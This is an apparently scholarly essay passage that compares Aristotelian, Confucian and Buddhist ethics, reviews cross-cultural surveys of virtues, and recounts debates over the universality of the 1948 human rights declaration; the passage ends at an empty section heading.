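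Rosemont and Ames also argue that roles are more concrete than virtues. If we see a man doing something dangerous, it may take us a long time to find out whether he is brave, foolhardy or merely thoughtless, but we never doubt who our mother is. This comparison is unfair, because recognising a brave man should be compared with recognising a *good* mother, which can take just as long. They are more persuasive when they say that Aristotle's virtues need not involve other people. Someone dining alone can refuse a third helping of dessert, but it is hard to be a good son alone. However, MacIntyre, replying to a similar criticism, said that for Aristotle people can develop their excellence only in households and political communities.

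A role ethicist also has to explain how anyone can criticise a role. In the Warp, Weft, and Way post *Role Ethics and Criticism*, the philosopher Stephen Angle imagines a simple version in which people should be like others in the same role. Nobody could then object to a cruel custom that most fathers followed. Rosemont and Ames have a better standard, judging conduct by whether it makes the particular relationships grow, and they stress the duty to remonstrate with parents. However, this standard applies to every role, so roles are no longer the most basic part of the theory.

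The textual evidence is mixed, as Connolly's *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* shows. The *Analects* distinguishes self from others and recommends self-examination. It also claims that a gentleman who went to live among barbarians would transform them, which suggests that he would bring something that did not depend on his old relationships. But the Chinese philosopher Chen Lai points out that a term for virtuous conduct appears in the *Analects*, *Mencius* and *Xunzi*, while the term for virtuous character appears in none of them. Van Norden would reply that the concept may be there without the word. P. J. Ivanhoe, another defender of the virtue reading, accepts that roles matter a great deal, but thinks they matter because people cultivate virtue in them.

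### A Kantian Confucius

The Taiwanese philosopher Lee Ming-huei rejects the virtue reading for a different reason. He follows Mou Zongsan, who interpreted Confucianism through Kant. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kantian readings are popular among contemporary Chinese commentators, but Western interpreters largely ignore them. This complicates the charge that Westerners impose their categories on China, because some leading Chinese philosophers have themselves chosen a Western category, Kantian ethics, rather than virtue ethics.

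Lee argues that every ethical theory is either teleological, meaning that it reduces moral goodness to welfare, or deontological, meaning that it does not. In *Analects* 4.16, Confucius contrasts the gentleman, who understands what is right, with the small man, who understands gain. Lee infers that Confucius did not reduce the right to the beneficial and was therefore a deontologist. Cokelet replies that by this standard Aristotle was a deontologist too, since he distinguished the noble from the advantageous and admired the man who dies for his city. Kant's theory is deontological because he explained moral goodness by a law of reason, and Lee would have to find a similar explanation in Confucius.

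Lee's two better pieces of evidence come from Confucius and Mencius. In *Analects* 12.1, Confucius says that *ren* comes from oneself and not from others, which sounds like Kant's view that a good will is always within reach. Mencius held that everyone has four "sprouts" of virtue: compassion, shame, deference, and a sense of right and wrong. Lee thinks these give all human beings access to moral truths that do not depend on culture. Cokelet answers that effort can be necessary without being enough. The members of an orchestra must each concentrate, but concentration will not help people who have never learned to play. Confucius himself said he was seventy before he could follow his heart's desires without doing wrong.

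### The look on a son's face

*Analects* 2.8 is a good test of these readings. When the student Zixia asks about *xiao*, Confucius replies that it all depends on showing the proper countenance. He says it hardly counts as *xiao* if young people merely help when there is work to do and defer to their elders when there is food and wine.

On a Kantian view, a son who pours his father's wine out of duty, but with a sullen face, has done what he could choose to do that evening. He should also try to improve his feelings, but his moral worth does not depend on whether he succeeds. Confucius seems to demand the right feelings as well. Lee can answer that in his version of Kantianism, feelings such as deference are a form of moral reason. But if everyone has the sprouts, Lee still needs to explain why this son is sullen and his brother is not. The obvious explanation is upbringing and practice, which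 is close to Aristotle's.

Cokelet makes a similar argument from Zai Wo's wish to shorten the mourning for his parents. Confucius blamed him for feeling at ease with a shorter period, and people cannot change such feelings at will. Confucius also told him to go ahead, which would have been bad advice if a moral law had required three years of mourning. The point about advice is less secure, since Confucius may have been sarcastic.

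Role ethics does better with 2.8, because the passage is about how a son behaves towards his parents and not about a quality he could have without them. But in explaining it, Rosemont and Ames write that we must not only perform our duties but "want to perform them", and an Aristotelian would say much the same about any virtue. Rosemont and Ames can insist that the wanting is part of the interaction and not a trait underlying it. Still, nobody would call a son filial if he felt this way for only one evening, so *xiao* must include something that lasts.

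The passage therefore fits an intermediate position best. Connolly suggests that Confucian virtues may be lasting qualities that we cannot define without mentioning a role. Mencius, for example, assigned affection to parents and children, and rightness to rulers and ministers. Angle goes further in *Role ethics as virtue ethics?* (Warp, Weft, and Way), asking whether role ethics and virtue ethics are two types of one broader kind of ethics. If so, Confucian ethics is closer to the Aristotelian row of the table than to the Kantian one, but an Aristotelian would have to accept that some virtues belong to people only as somebody's child, friend or ruler.

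### Three readings of Buddhist ethics

Scholars of Buddhism disagree at least as much. Damien Keown proposed that Aristotle's virtue ethics is the closest Western analogue to Buddhist ethics, and according to Fink, many scholars accepted this before Charles Goodman and Barbra Clayton challenged it. In *Karma, Character, and Consequentialism*, Keown argues that the fundamental effect of a deed is to change the character of the person who does it. Lying, for instance, makes a person lie more easily. On this view, the doctrine of karma does not favour consequentialism, though it might seem to because it teaches that good deeds bring good results for the person who does them.

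Keown also rejects the idea that Buddhism has one morality for lay people, who seek merit and a good rebirth, and another for monks, who seek the wisdom that ends rebirth. He places everyone on a single path, on which virtue and happiness grow together and finally make up nirvana. This resembles *eudaimonia*, but Indian Philosophy Blog's *Aristotelian vs. Buddhist eudaimonia* (2020) objects that Aristotle's flourishing includes satisfying ordinary desires, such as those for status, a partner and children, while Buddhists aim to replace those desires with the desire for nirvana. In his later work Keown argues that the orthodox tradition has undervalued worldly goods. This argument brings Buddhism closer to Aristotle, but partly by correcting what many Buddhists have taught.

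Goodman (2013), in *Consequentialism, Agent-Neutrality, and Mahāyāna Ethics*, relies on the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva. Śāntideva was agent-neutral, which means he thought everyone has the same reason to relieve any given person's suffering. Aristotle's virtuous man is much less impartial. Śāntideva also praised radical altruism and held that compassionate people should break Buddhist moral commitments when this would have good results.

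This evidence is not enough by Cokelet's test, because it concerns only what Śāntideva told people to do. An Aristotelian who believed that a well-functioning human being is completely impartial would give the same advice, on the grounds that such a life is noble. Some Buddhists in Tibet and East Asia came fairly close to this view when they taught that everyone has an inherent potential to become a Buddha. Goodman is right only if welfare is the only basic good. But many Mahāyāna Buddhists hold that conceptual beliefs are at best useful conventions, never absolutely true. Goodman applies this to the belief in separate persons, and Cokelet asks why it would not apply equally to the belief that suffering is bad, which would leave nothing of real value to maximise.

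Garfield (2011), in *What is it like to be a bodhisattva?*, rejects both classifications. Śāntideva's main work is a guide to living as a bodhisattva. Garfield reads it as moral phenomenology, an account of how moral life feels from the inside and how that experience can change. In this account, people start out living in fear of death, mostly without knowing it. To keep the fear away, they treat themselves and their possessions as permanent, and this confusion produces the attachment and aversion that lead to vice. Someone who notices the fear can begin to train in mindfulness, patience, enthusiasm and meditation. By the end of the training, people experience themselves as impermanent and dependent on others, and compassion comes naturally.

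Garfield argues that Śāntideva's ethics is not virtue ethics because its point is to benefit others as well as oneself, not to be a good person. But Aristotle's virtuous people do not act in order to be good people either, and virtue has always involved perception. Garfield has a stronger argument that Śāntideva's ethics is not consequentialist, since Śāntideva never balances one being's suffering against another's happiness. Even so, Garfield takes from Śāntideva the idea that suffering is bad no matter whose it is, which sounds like a basic fact about welfare. Śāntideva may have thought that welfare is what fundamentally matters without wanting anyone to add it up, a view that Cokelet says some modern philosophers hold.

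Each reading also depends on which Buddhists the scholar studies. Keown works mainly on the older Theravāda texts, while Goodman and Garfield read Mahāyāna ones. Vélez de Cea (2013) applied Goodman's test to the Dalai Lama's ethics in *The Dalai Lama and the Nature of Buddhist Ethics* and found a pluralistic kind of virtue ethics.

### Character without a lasting self

Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self behind our changing bodies and states of mind. They hold that what we call a person is a series of connected events. Śāntideva based an argument for altruism on this doctrine.

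1. People protect themselves against future pain, although it does not hurt them now.
2. Strictly speaking, someone else will feel that pain, because a series of events is no more a real thing than an army is.
3. Suffering therefore has no owner, and it cannot matter whose it is.
4. If any suffering ought to be relieved, all of it should be.

The weak point is that someone could accept the first three steps and stop caring about their own future pain as well. Śāntideva replies that nobody disputes that suffering should be relieved. This is hardly a proof, but it will satisfy most people. Goodman reads the argument as supporting consequentialism. Garfield emphasises that readers are meant to meditate on such thoughts until they see other people differently.

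The absence of a lasting self does not rule out a settled character, as Śāntideva's own example of an army suggests. Even if an army is nothing more than its soldiers, training can make one army disciplined while another is unruly. In the same way, each patient response can make the next one more likely, even without a permanent self. Character needs continuity, and karma as Keown understands it provides that.

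Buddhist virtues may still differ from Aristotle's. *Buddhist Ethics and the Bodhisattva Path*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a recent virtue reading of Śāntideva by the philosopher Harris, who argues that the Buddhist terms refer mainly to present states of mind. Compassion, for example, is a present wish to remove suffering rather than the habit of having that wish. Training would then make such states more frequent and reliable.

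The doctrine is a greater threat to other parts of Aristotle's ethics. Śāntideva wrote that pride causes suffering and grows out of delusion about the self, so he would have thought Aristotle's great-souled man badly confused. He would also have disagreed with the Confucians. Rosemont and Ames replace the separate self with particular relationships, which makes a man's duties to his own mother especially important, whereas Śāntideva rejected the self to show that her suffering matters no more than a stranger's.

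### Is virtue ethics already worldwide?

These disputes weaken the claim, sometimes made by defenders of a worldwide virtue ethics, that little remains to be done because Greece, China and India all arrived at it independently. If "virtue ethics" means only that people praise good character, it is found almost everywhere, including among Kantians and utilitarians. If it means that character explains what is good, as it does for Aristotle, the case for counting Confucian ethics is plausible but disputed, and the case for Buddhist ethics is more doubtful. Slingerland's parallels between Aristotle and the *Analects* are real, but similar methods of training do not show that people agree about why the resulting character is good.

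The critic also faces some difficulty, because the objection's first premise is that virtue ethics arose separately in several places. If Confucian and Buddhist ethics are not virtue ethics, the critic has to say instead that several kinds of ethics did. The charge of injustice then becomes more serious, because Confucians and Buddhists would have to accept a foreign view of what ethics is about as well as a foreign list of virtues. But the charge applies only to proposals that require them to accept that view. Someone can ask a Buddhist for help with anger, or a Confucian for help with an ageing parent, without first deciding whether the answer is virtue ethics.

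Even the strongest opponents of the label "virtue ethics" do not want to keep the traditions apart. Rosemont and Ames offer role ethics to the whole world, arguing that every culture has parents, children, neighbours and friends. Angle worries that presenting it as a replacement for Western theories would give Confucians less chance to contribute to other people's debates and learn from them. Van Norden has already used Confucian and Daoist texts to argue that Aristotle and Aquinas recognised too few kinds of flourishing life, adding lives of skilled activity, art and loving relationships. An Aristotelian can accept that correction without deciding whether Confucius was a virtue ethicist.

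## Surveys of virtues across texts, nations and small societies

A philosopher who compares two or three traditions can pick passages that make them look alike or far apart. Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to avoid this by collecting large numbers of virtues from classic texts, online questionnaires and ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). Their results bear mainly on the objection's second premise, that different traditions put different virtues at the centre. If the strong reading of that premise is right and the lists hardly overlap, surveys this large should show it.

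### Six virtues in eight traditions

In *Shared Virtue* (2005), the psychologists Katherine Dahlsgaard, Christopher Peterson and Martin Seligman surveyed influential texts from Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism, Hinduism, ancient Athens, Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and concluded that six virtues recur. Peterson and Seligman's VIA ("Values in Action") classification divides these six into 24 narrower "character strengths". *Character strengths in 75 nations* (McGrath, 2014) sets it out as follows.

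| Core virtue | Character strengths |
|---|---|
| Wisdom | Creativity, curiosity, judgement, love of learning, perspective |
| Courage | Bravery, perseverance, honesty, zest |
| Humanity | Love, kindness, social intelligence |
| Justice | Teamwork, fairness, leadership |
| Temperance | Forgiveness, modesty, prudence, self-regulation |
| Transcendence | Appreciation of beauty, gratitude, hope, humour, spirituality |

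Virtues from different traditions seldom match exactly, so Dahlsgaard and her colleagues looked for "coherent resemblance". Roughly, two virtues count as the same if they resemble each other more than they resemble any of the other five core virtues. Chinese and Greek ideas of justice may differ, for instance, but they have more in common with each other than with wisdom. Because the test is comparative and does not measure how close the resemblance is, two virtues that count as the same can still differ considerably.

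The Confucian entries show how much the results depend on how virtues are sorted. *Ren*, humaneness, fits humanity well, and *yi*, rightness, matches justice reasonably well. *Li*, ritual propriety, is harder to place. Stichter and Saunders (2018), in *Positive psychology and virtue*, report an objection from the philosopher Nancy Snow, who doubts that *li* and *yi* mean what Plato, Aristotle or present-day Americans mean by justice, although the VIA classification groups them all together. The grouping is partly defensible, because the classification defines justice broadly as whatever contributes to a healthy community, and Confucius thought ritual did that. But *li* also governs what people do when they are alone. It could equally go under temperance, because it restrains people, or under transcendence, because it connects them with their ancestors and Heaven.

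Confucius names neither temperance nor transcendence as a virtue, but Dahlsgaard and her colleagues infer both from the themes of his teaching. They have some grounds for this, since Confucius explains *ren* in *Analects* 12.1 as restraining oneself and returning to *li*, and he believed that Heaven had given him a task. But almost any long book about how to live includes something about self-restraint and about things larger than the individual, so researchers who count themes as well as named virtues are likely to find all six in whatever texts they study. *Xiao*, devotion to parents, is not listed as a separate strength. The nearest strength is love, which McGrath explains as valuing close relations with others, without mentioning parents.

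The choice of texts also made agreement more likely. The survey left out cultures without readily available texts, so it could not show whether people without scriptures or philosophical books admire the same things. According to Snow, the VIA researchers also omitted some traditions and texts that did not fit the pattern they saw emerging.

McGrath and his colleagues later regrouped the strengths under three virtues instead of six: caring, inquisitiveness and self-control. Stichter and Saunders point out that justice and wisdom would then disappear unless someone added them to the list of strengths. Practical wisdom is missing from both versions. The psychologist Hyemin Han and the philosopher Christian Miller consider this a serious omission, because people need practical wisdom when two strengths conflict, as honesty and kindness sometimes do.

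### A million volunteers

McGrath used the classification to find out whether people in different countries describe themselves in similar ways. Between 2002 and 2012, 1,063,921 adults in 75 countries, with at least 150 in each, completed an online questionnaire with ten statements for each strength. They used a five-point scale to rate how well each of the 240 statements, such as "I love to learn new things", described them. McGrath ranked the 24 strengths within each country and compared every ranking with the American one.

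The rankings were similar across countries. People were most likely to call themselves honest, fair, kind, curious and good at thinking things through. They rated themselves lowest on self-regulation, modesty, prudence and spirituality. Fairness was among the top five in every country. The average correlation with the American ranking was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. It was 0.99 for Canada, 0.72 for China and 0.60 for Indonesia. The lowest, 0.49, came from a sample of 171 people in Paraguay that McGrath thinks may be an aberration.

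Some rankings differed widely between countries. Spirituality came last in the United Kingdom but was among the top five in Indonesia, Kenya and Pakistan. Chinese respondents ranked appreciation of beauty third, while Americans ranked it fifteenth.

These volunteers were not typical of their countries. About 60 per cent lived in the United States, 87 per cent had attended college, and most probably answered in English. All had internet access and enough interest in their own character to work through 240 statements. Graduates in two countries may resemble each other more than they resemble farmers in their own country. The results give this some support, since rankings in richer countries tended to be closer to the American one.

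A better sample would not remove the main difficulty, which is that people answering the questionnaire describe what they are like rather than what they admire. Modesty ranks near the bottom in all 75 countries. This may be because few people value it, because many value it but think they fall short, or because modest people hesitate to call themselves modest. Some of the similarity between countries may also come from the wording. If the statements about fairness are easier to agree with than those about self-control, fairness will tend to rank higher everywhere.

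McGrath acknowledges that the answers do not show a culture's attitude to the strengths. He still thinks they cast doubt on whether cultures differ substantially in how much they value each strength, but the evidence for that is weak.

Snow and Miller have further doubts about what the questionnaire measures. Snow points out that two people who give the same answer about forgiveness may mean different things by it, depending on their culture and their position within it. Miller objects that most of the statements are about behaviour and few are about motives, so the questionnaire does not easily distinguish an honest person from someone who deals fairly only for fear of getting caught.

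The study is still some evidence of a shared self-image, at least among people who use the internet and take an interest in character. If educated people in some of these countries despised fairness or kindness, they would probably not have claimed those traits so readily.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in sixty societies

Ethnographies cover many of the people whom classic texts and websites miss. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, examined 3,460 paragraphs about morality from ethnographies of 60 societies, including the Maasai, the Copper Inuit and the Highland Scots. These societies come from a standard sample that anthropologists designed to represent all the world's regions and reduce the risk of counting related cultures more than once.

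Curry and colleagues were testing the theory of "morality-as-cooperation", which holds that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of living together. It relies on game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do. In many such situations, everyone can gain. For example, if two men want the same field, both avoid injury when the newcomer gives way to the man who already holds it. The theory therefore predicts that people everywhere will approve of respecting property. By similar reasoning, they should also approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors and dividing disputed goods fairly.

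Coders read each paragraph and decided whether it contained evidence that people considered any of the seven behaviours morally good or bad. Words like "virtuous" or "duty" counted as evidence of approval, as did any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights", while words like "sinful" or "shameful" counted as evidence of disapproval. Two of the authors coded every paragraph. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. Before these discussions, their agreement was moderate overall, good for property and poor for fairness, mainly because the third coder had counted sharing of any kind as fairness.

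The coders found 962 moral judgements about the seven behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared no one. In Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, Curry concludes that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

The data do not support so strong a claim. The coders found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, and they found fairness in just nine of the 60. Curry and colleagues think most of the gaps reflect thin records, and they found more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the records. That explanation is plausible, but a gap in the records is not evidence that a society shared the value. The coding rule also made favourable results easy to get, since "property rights" is more likely to be the anthropologist's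 phrase than a translation of anything the villagers said.

The categories are also very broad. Reciprocity includes both seeking revenge for an injury and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands revenge and one that urges forgiveness would both count as valuing it. The theory also predicts that people will admire humility and deference as well as displays of strength, so admiration for Aristotle's great-souled man and for a humble Christian would both be evidence for it.

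Nevertheless, the coders looked for a society that condemned helping relatives, returning favours or being brave, and found none. This is evidence against the view that moral codes can vary without limit.

### What the theory leaves out

*Current Anthropology* published several comments with the study. The psychologist Paul Bloom asks what would refute the theory, and observes that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add the examples of the Indian prohibition on killing cows and the widespread ban on selling kidneys. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly argues that the theory neglects disgust and the moral ideal of purity.

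Curry and colleagues reply that sexual morality may be cooperation about sex, and that Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family. They also accept that people will condemn a cooperative act if it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Each explanation may be correct, but with so much room for interpretation, it is hard to think of a moral rule that would count against the theory.

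David Wong's comment matters most for virtue ethics. He agrees that morality promotes cooperation, but thinks it also gives people ideals of character and of a worthwhile life. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual performed with grace and spontaneity partly because it is beautiful. Curry and colleagues reply that people have many goals besides cooperation, but that only the cooperative ones are moral. This reply defends the theory by narrowing what counts as moral. Much of the disagreement between Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha is about ideals for a whole life, such as *eudaimonia* and the *dao*, so a survey of cooperative behaviour would miss most of it.

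### From 60 societies to 256

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies. They compiled lists of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and counted how often the words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. They then used the earlier hand coding to estimate from these counts which values were present in each society. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

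| Value | 60 societies, by hand | Same 60, by computer | All 256, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Respect for property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The two methods often disagree about the same societies. They differ on bravery partly because the computer's word lists for it also included generosity, but that does not explain the difference for fairness. The computer identified 579 paragraphs as being about family values, and the human coders had agreed about only 110 of them. Counting words also cannot separate praise from blame, because "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" receive the same score.

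Alfano and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They argue that the method probably exaggerates by about the same amount in the 196 new societies as in the original 60, so the true figures for the two groups are probably similar. This is a reasonable guess, but the larger study then depends heavily on the smaller one. The larger study is also not a fully independent test, since Curry worked on both and both used the same archive.

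The examples they quote are more revealing than the totals. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting. Their heroes are healers, and a proud or violent-tempered man is a misfit among them. Another reported that the Navajo recognise no moral obligation to return a gift, although a third described them as careful to repay every debt. Alfano and colleagues suggest that such cases show values competing with one another rather than a society rejecting one of them. The !Kung may well admire other forms of courage, such as facing illness or hunger, but the quoted passage does not mention any.

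Archives of this kind have weaknesses that no coding method can fix. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment in 15 cultures, warns that databases built from ethnographies have systematically missing information and unrepresentative samples. Ethnographies also record what an outsider thought worth writing down. They often describe a people as a whole, and may leave out disagreements between old and young or men and women.

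Other researchers begin with local ideas of goodness instead of a list of their own. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues (2018), in *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior*, studied what being good or bad means to more than 600 people at eight sites, including foragers, herders and people who depend entirely on markets. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* tries to derive moral categories from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment. These methods are closer to Snow's recommendation to interview people within a culture about what their virtues mean to them. They also allow *xiao* or *li* to appear as a virtue in its own right.

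### Whose virtues are on the list?

In *The politics of virtue*, Kinghorn (2017) argues that no method could produce a neutral list of virtues. Following Aristotle and Aquinas, Kinghorn defines virtues as habits that enable a political community to flourish, so, on this view, every classification reflects the needs and hopes of a particular community. The VIA classification reflects those of modern liberal democracy, which makes its virtues useful and sometimes cross-cultural, but not universal.

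A comparison of the two lists supports Kinghorn. Curry and colleagues found moral approval of respect for superiors in 35 of their 60 societies, but the 24 VIA strengths include creativity and curiosity and leave out obedience and respect for elders. The VIA list also describes fairness as treating all people equally, which would suit Upright Gong, who testified against his father, better than it would suit Confucius. Village elders would probably have chosen different virtues.

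The best answer to Kinghorn is that communities share many needs. All of them must raise children and keep agreements, and most have had enemies. If virtues are habits that help a community flourish, different communities' lists of virtues should overlap. The ethnographies suggest that they do, even though most of the 60 societies were not liberal democracies. Kinghorn's own definition of virtue is also meant to apply to every community, so Kinghorn's argument relies on at least one general truth about virtue.

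This answer works well for reciprocity and care for relatives, which every community seems to need. It works less well for creativity or for fairness as equal treatment, which many communities have managed without. Kinghorn is therefore right about the VIA list as a whole, though not about every item on it. Tying virtues too closely to a community's needs is also dangerous. Stichter worries that character education would then teach people to fit into their society when they ought to be improving it. Aristotle's practical wisdom would help, because people who have it can ask whether a custom serves the community.

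### How agreement depends on description

People agree more on thin accounts of a virtue than on thick ones, and the surveys show this in the case of respect for property.

| Description | What the ethnographies record |
|---|---|
| Respect other people's property in some form | Approval in 54 of 60 societies |
| Never steal, even from outsiders | Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and villagers on Wogeo, off New Guinea, treated young men's raids on another village's gardens as a good joke |
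| Respect particular rules about who may own what | Wide variation, including over whether women or children may own things and whether people may own each other |

The coders' instructions defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so they already allowed for the second row. Curry and colleagues also say that they would have found each value less often if they had divided property into narrower categories. Almost everyone therefore accepts "respect property", but a Bedouin herdsman and the owner of the cattle he took would apply it very differently.

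These data best support agreement on vocabulary. People in most societies could begin a discussion of virtue under headings such as courage, reciprocity and care for relatives, although researchers supplied those headings. This helps Nussbaum, whose method needs shared areas of life before debate can start. The clear overlap between the lists also makes the strong reading of the second premise hard to defend. The weak reading is still defensible, since Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others the reverse.

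The surveys also provide some support for agreement on conclusions, but only for rough norms such as looking after relatives and not robbing neighbours. They did not measure how people resolve conflicts between these norms. They hardly tested agreement on structure, because none examined whether people regard virtues as settled traits that require practice and good judgement. They provide no support for agreement on content, as the example of property suggests.

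The third premise is that there is no neutral standard, and none of the surveys provides one. A value can be widespread without being right. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, but a Buddhist would not take that majority as a reason to give up forgiveness.

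## Human rights, Asian values and agreement without a shared tradition

Even if nearly every society approves of looking after relatives and not robbing neighbours, outsiders may have no right to hold others to norms that those people did not help write. The United Nations faced this problem in 1947, when its Commission on Human Rights began drafting a declaration for the whole world. That June the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote a protest, which appeared as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). He asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings and not merely express "the values prevalent in the countries of Western Europe and America". Critics call a worldwide list of virtues unjust for the same reason.

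### The argument from respect for cultures

Herskovits had colonialism in mind. He thought most peoples were content to live and let live, but that Europeans and Americans, with their weapons, economic motives and missionary religion, treated cultural difference as "a summons to action". They called conquest the "white man's burden" and told the conquered that their beliefs were superstitions.

1. People develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures.
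2. Nobody has discovered a technique for judging one culture better than another.
3. Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration that grows out of one culture's moral code is less applicable to mankind as a whole.

He concluded that the declaration should include a right to live by one's own traditions, and that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom.

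Bernard Williams attacked this kind of argument in his book *Morality* (1972), calling it the anthropologist's heresy. He objected that relativists treat every moral judgement as relative to a society except their own judgement that interfering with other societies is wrong. If that judgement is relative too, then by the relativists' own standard, a Roman general whose code praised conquest did nothing wrong.

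Williams's reply defeats any attempt to derive the duty of respect from the second and third principles, but it does not affect the first, which is not relativist. When Herskovits wrote that people cannot develop fully while those with power over them call their way of life inferior, he was making a claim about what harms human beings anywhere. He also appealed to the colonisers' own values, complaining of people who "stress the virtue of humility and are themselves arrogant". A critic can therefore give up relativism, treat respect as a universal value and still make the charge of injustice.

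But respect then has limits, because some customs also stop people from developing. Herskovits struggled with this when he considered states that oppress their own citizens or conquer weaker peoples. He suggested that their people's underlying cultural values might restrain these states. Another anthropologist, Julian Steward, complained in 1948 that this looked like a loophole for excluding Nazi Germany, and that it conceded the whole position.

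Half a century later, members of the American Anthropological Association adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999). *AAA Committee for Human Rights Plans Third Declaration* (Anthropology News, 2014) describes it as an implicit response to the earlier statement. The members took the Universal Declaration as their baseline and accepted a responsibility to "protest and oppose" when any society denies people the chance to realise their capacity for culture. Under the declaration, people may keep or change their way of life as long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others.

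By 2020, the American Anthropological Association had dropped Herskovits's relativism but kept much of his concern. Its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of rights on another. It also notes that Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, although his text later came to look like the association's official position.

### Chang and Article 1

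A week before the date on Herskovits's statement, the Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang was trying to make the declaration less Western. Chang was vice-chairman of the Commission on Human Rights, under Eleanor Roosevelt, and had studied under the American philosopher John Dewey at Columbia University. The draft of Article 1 described human beings as having reason. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 8th meeting* (1947), Chang wanted to add an idea that he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness", and he offered "sympathy" as an English equivalent. He meant *ren*, whose character combines the signs for "person" and "two".

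The final version of Article 1 says that human beings are "endowed with reason and conscience" and should treat one another "in a spirit of brotherhood". Lucas Tse, in the University of Oxford's *Chinese have no concept of human rights*, observes that "conscience" differed from what Chang had proposed. In English the word suggests an inner voice that judges one's own conduct, while *ren* is a response to another person. "Brotherhood" is arguably closer to *ren*, but it came from the French tradition of liberty, equality and fraternity. A Confucian virtue therefore influenced Article 1, though a reader who did not know the history would hardly notice it.

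Chang had more success in keeping ideas out of the declaration. Brazil wanted the article to state that God had created human beings in his own image, and the draft already said that they were endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. At the United Nations' *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948) on the declaration, Chang reminded the delegates that the Chinese were a large part of humanity and had their own ideals, including good manners, decorum and propriety (*li*). He said he would not propose that the declaration mention manners, and he hoped his colleagues would be equally considerate and withdraw amendments that raised metaphysical problems. Brazil withdrew its amendment, and the committee deleted "by nature" by 26 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions, according to records quoted in National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*.

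Chang wanted the declaration to cover more than claims against the state. He insisted on keeping both sentences of Article 1 together, because the rights would look more selfish without the reference to brotherhood. According to Roth (2022), in *P.C. Chang and the Quest for a Global Ethic*, Chang saw the declaration's main purpose as moral education. Roth adds that the declaration includes virtues such as tolerance, generosity and benevolence, but of these words only "tolerance" appears in the text. Liou (2019), in *The Evolution of Educator P.-C. Chang's Thinking*, concludes that Chang did more to make the declaration universal than to make it Confucian. This seems right, and it makes the case useful here because Chang was steeped in Confucian ethics but helped to write a text that people can accept without being Confucian.

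### Maritain's anecdote and the UNESCO inquiry

In the spring of 1947, while the commission was drafting, the UN agency UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires to thinkers around the world, asking about the philosophical basis of human rights. It received about sixty replies. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) reprints several, two of which connect rights with virtues.

The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu wrote that under Confucian ethics, people should fulfil their duties to their neighbours rather than claim rights. Early translators struggled to find a Chinese word for "rights", and the term that Chinese writers eventually adopted literally means "power and interest". But Lo argued that the Chinese already had the idea, since they had long recognised a right to overthrow a tyrant, and Mencius held that the people matter more than the sovereign.

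The Indian political scientist S. V. Puntambekar listed ten essentials of a good life, which he traced to Manu, the legendary Hindu lawgiver, and the Buddha. Five are social freedoms, such as freedom from violence, want and exploitation. The other five are virtues. They include compassion and knowledge, but also freedom of thought and freedom from fear, which a Western liberal would probably count as social freedoms. Puntambekar thought that freedoms without virtues would lead to conflict and chaos.

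The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to *Human Rights* (1949), the collected replies to a UNESCO survey. He told of a meeting at which someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they did agree, provided nobody asked them why. The survey had little to do with the Universal Declaration, although people often quote this story to explain how the Declaration came about. Most members of the commission drafting the Declaration did not know that UNESCO was conducting the survey, and in December 1947 they voted 8 to 4 against distributing its report.

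In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale also rejects the later claim that the survey proved human rights are universal. The sixty people who replied were not a representative sample of the world's traditions, and some had serious doubts. The British poet Herbert Read wrote that rights and freedoms did not seem to him to exist on a universal scale. Herskovits's protest was also a reply to the survey.

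Unlike the people in Maritain's anecdote, the drafters did ask one another why they supported these rights. The Lebanese delegate Charles Malik, an admirer of Aquinas, gave a monologue on him in Roosevelt's apartment, and Chang muttered that the group might spend a few months studying Chinese philosophy. Neither man persuaded the other, but they remained friends and agreed on a text that left that question open.

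### Who was missing

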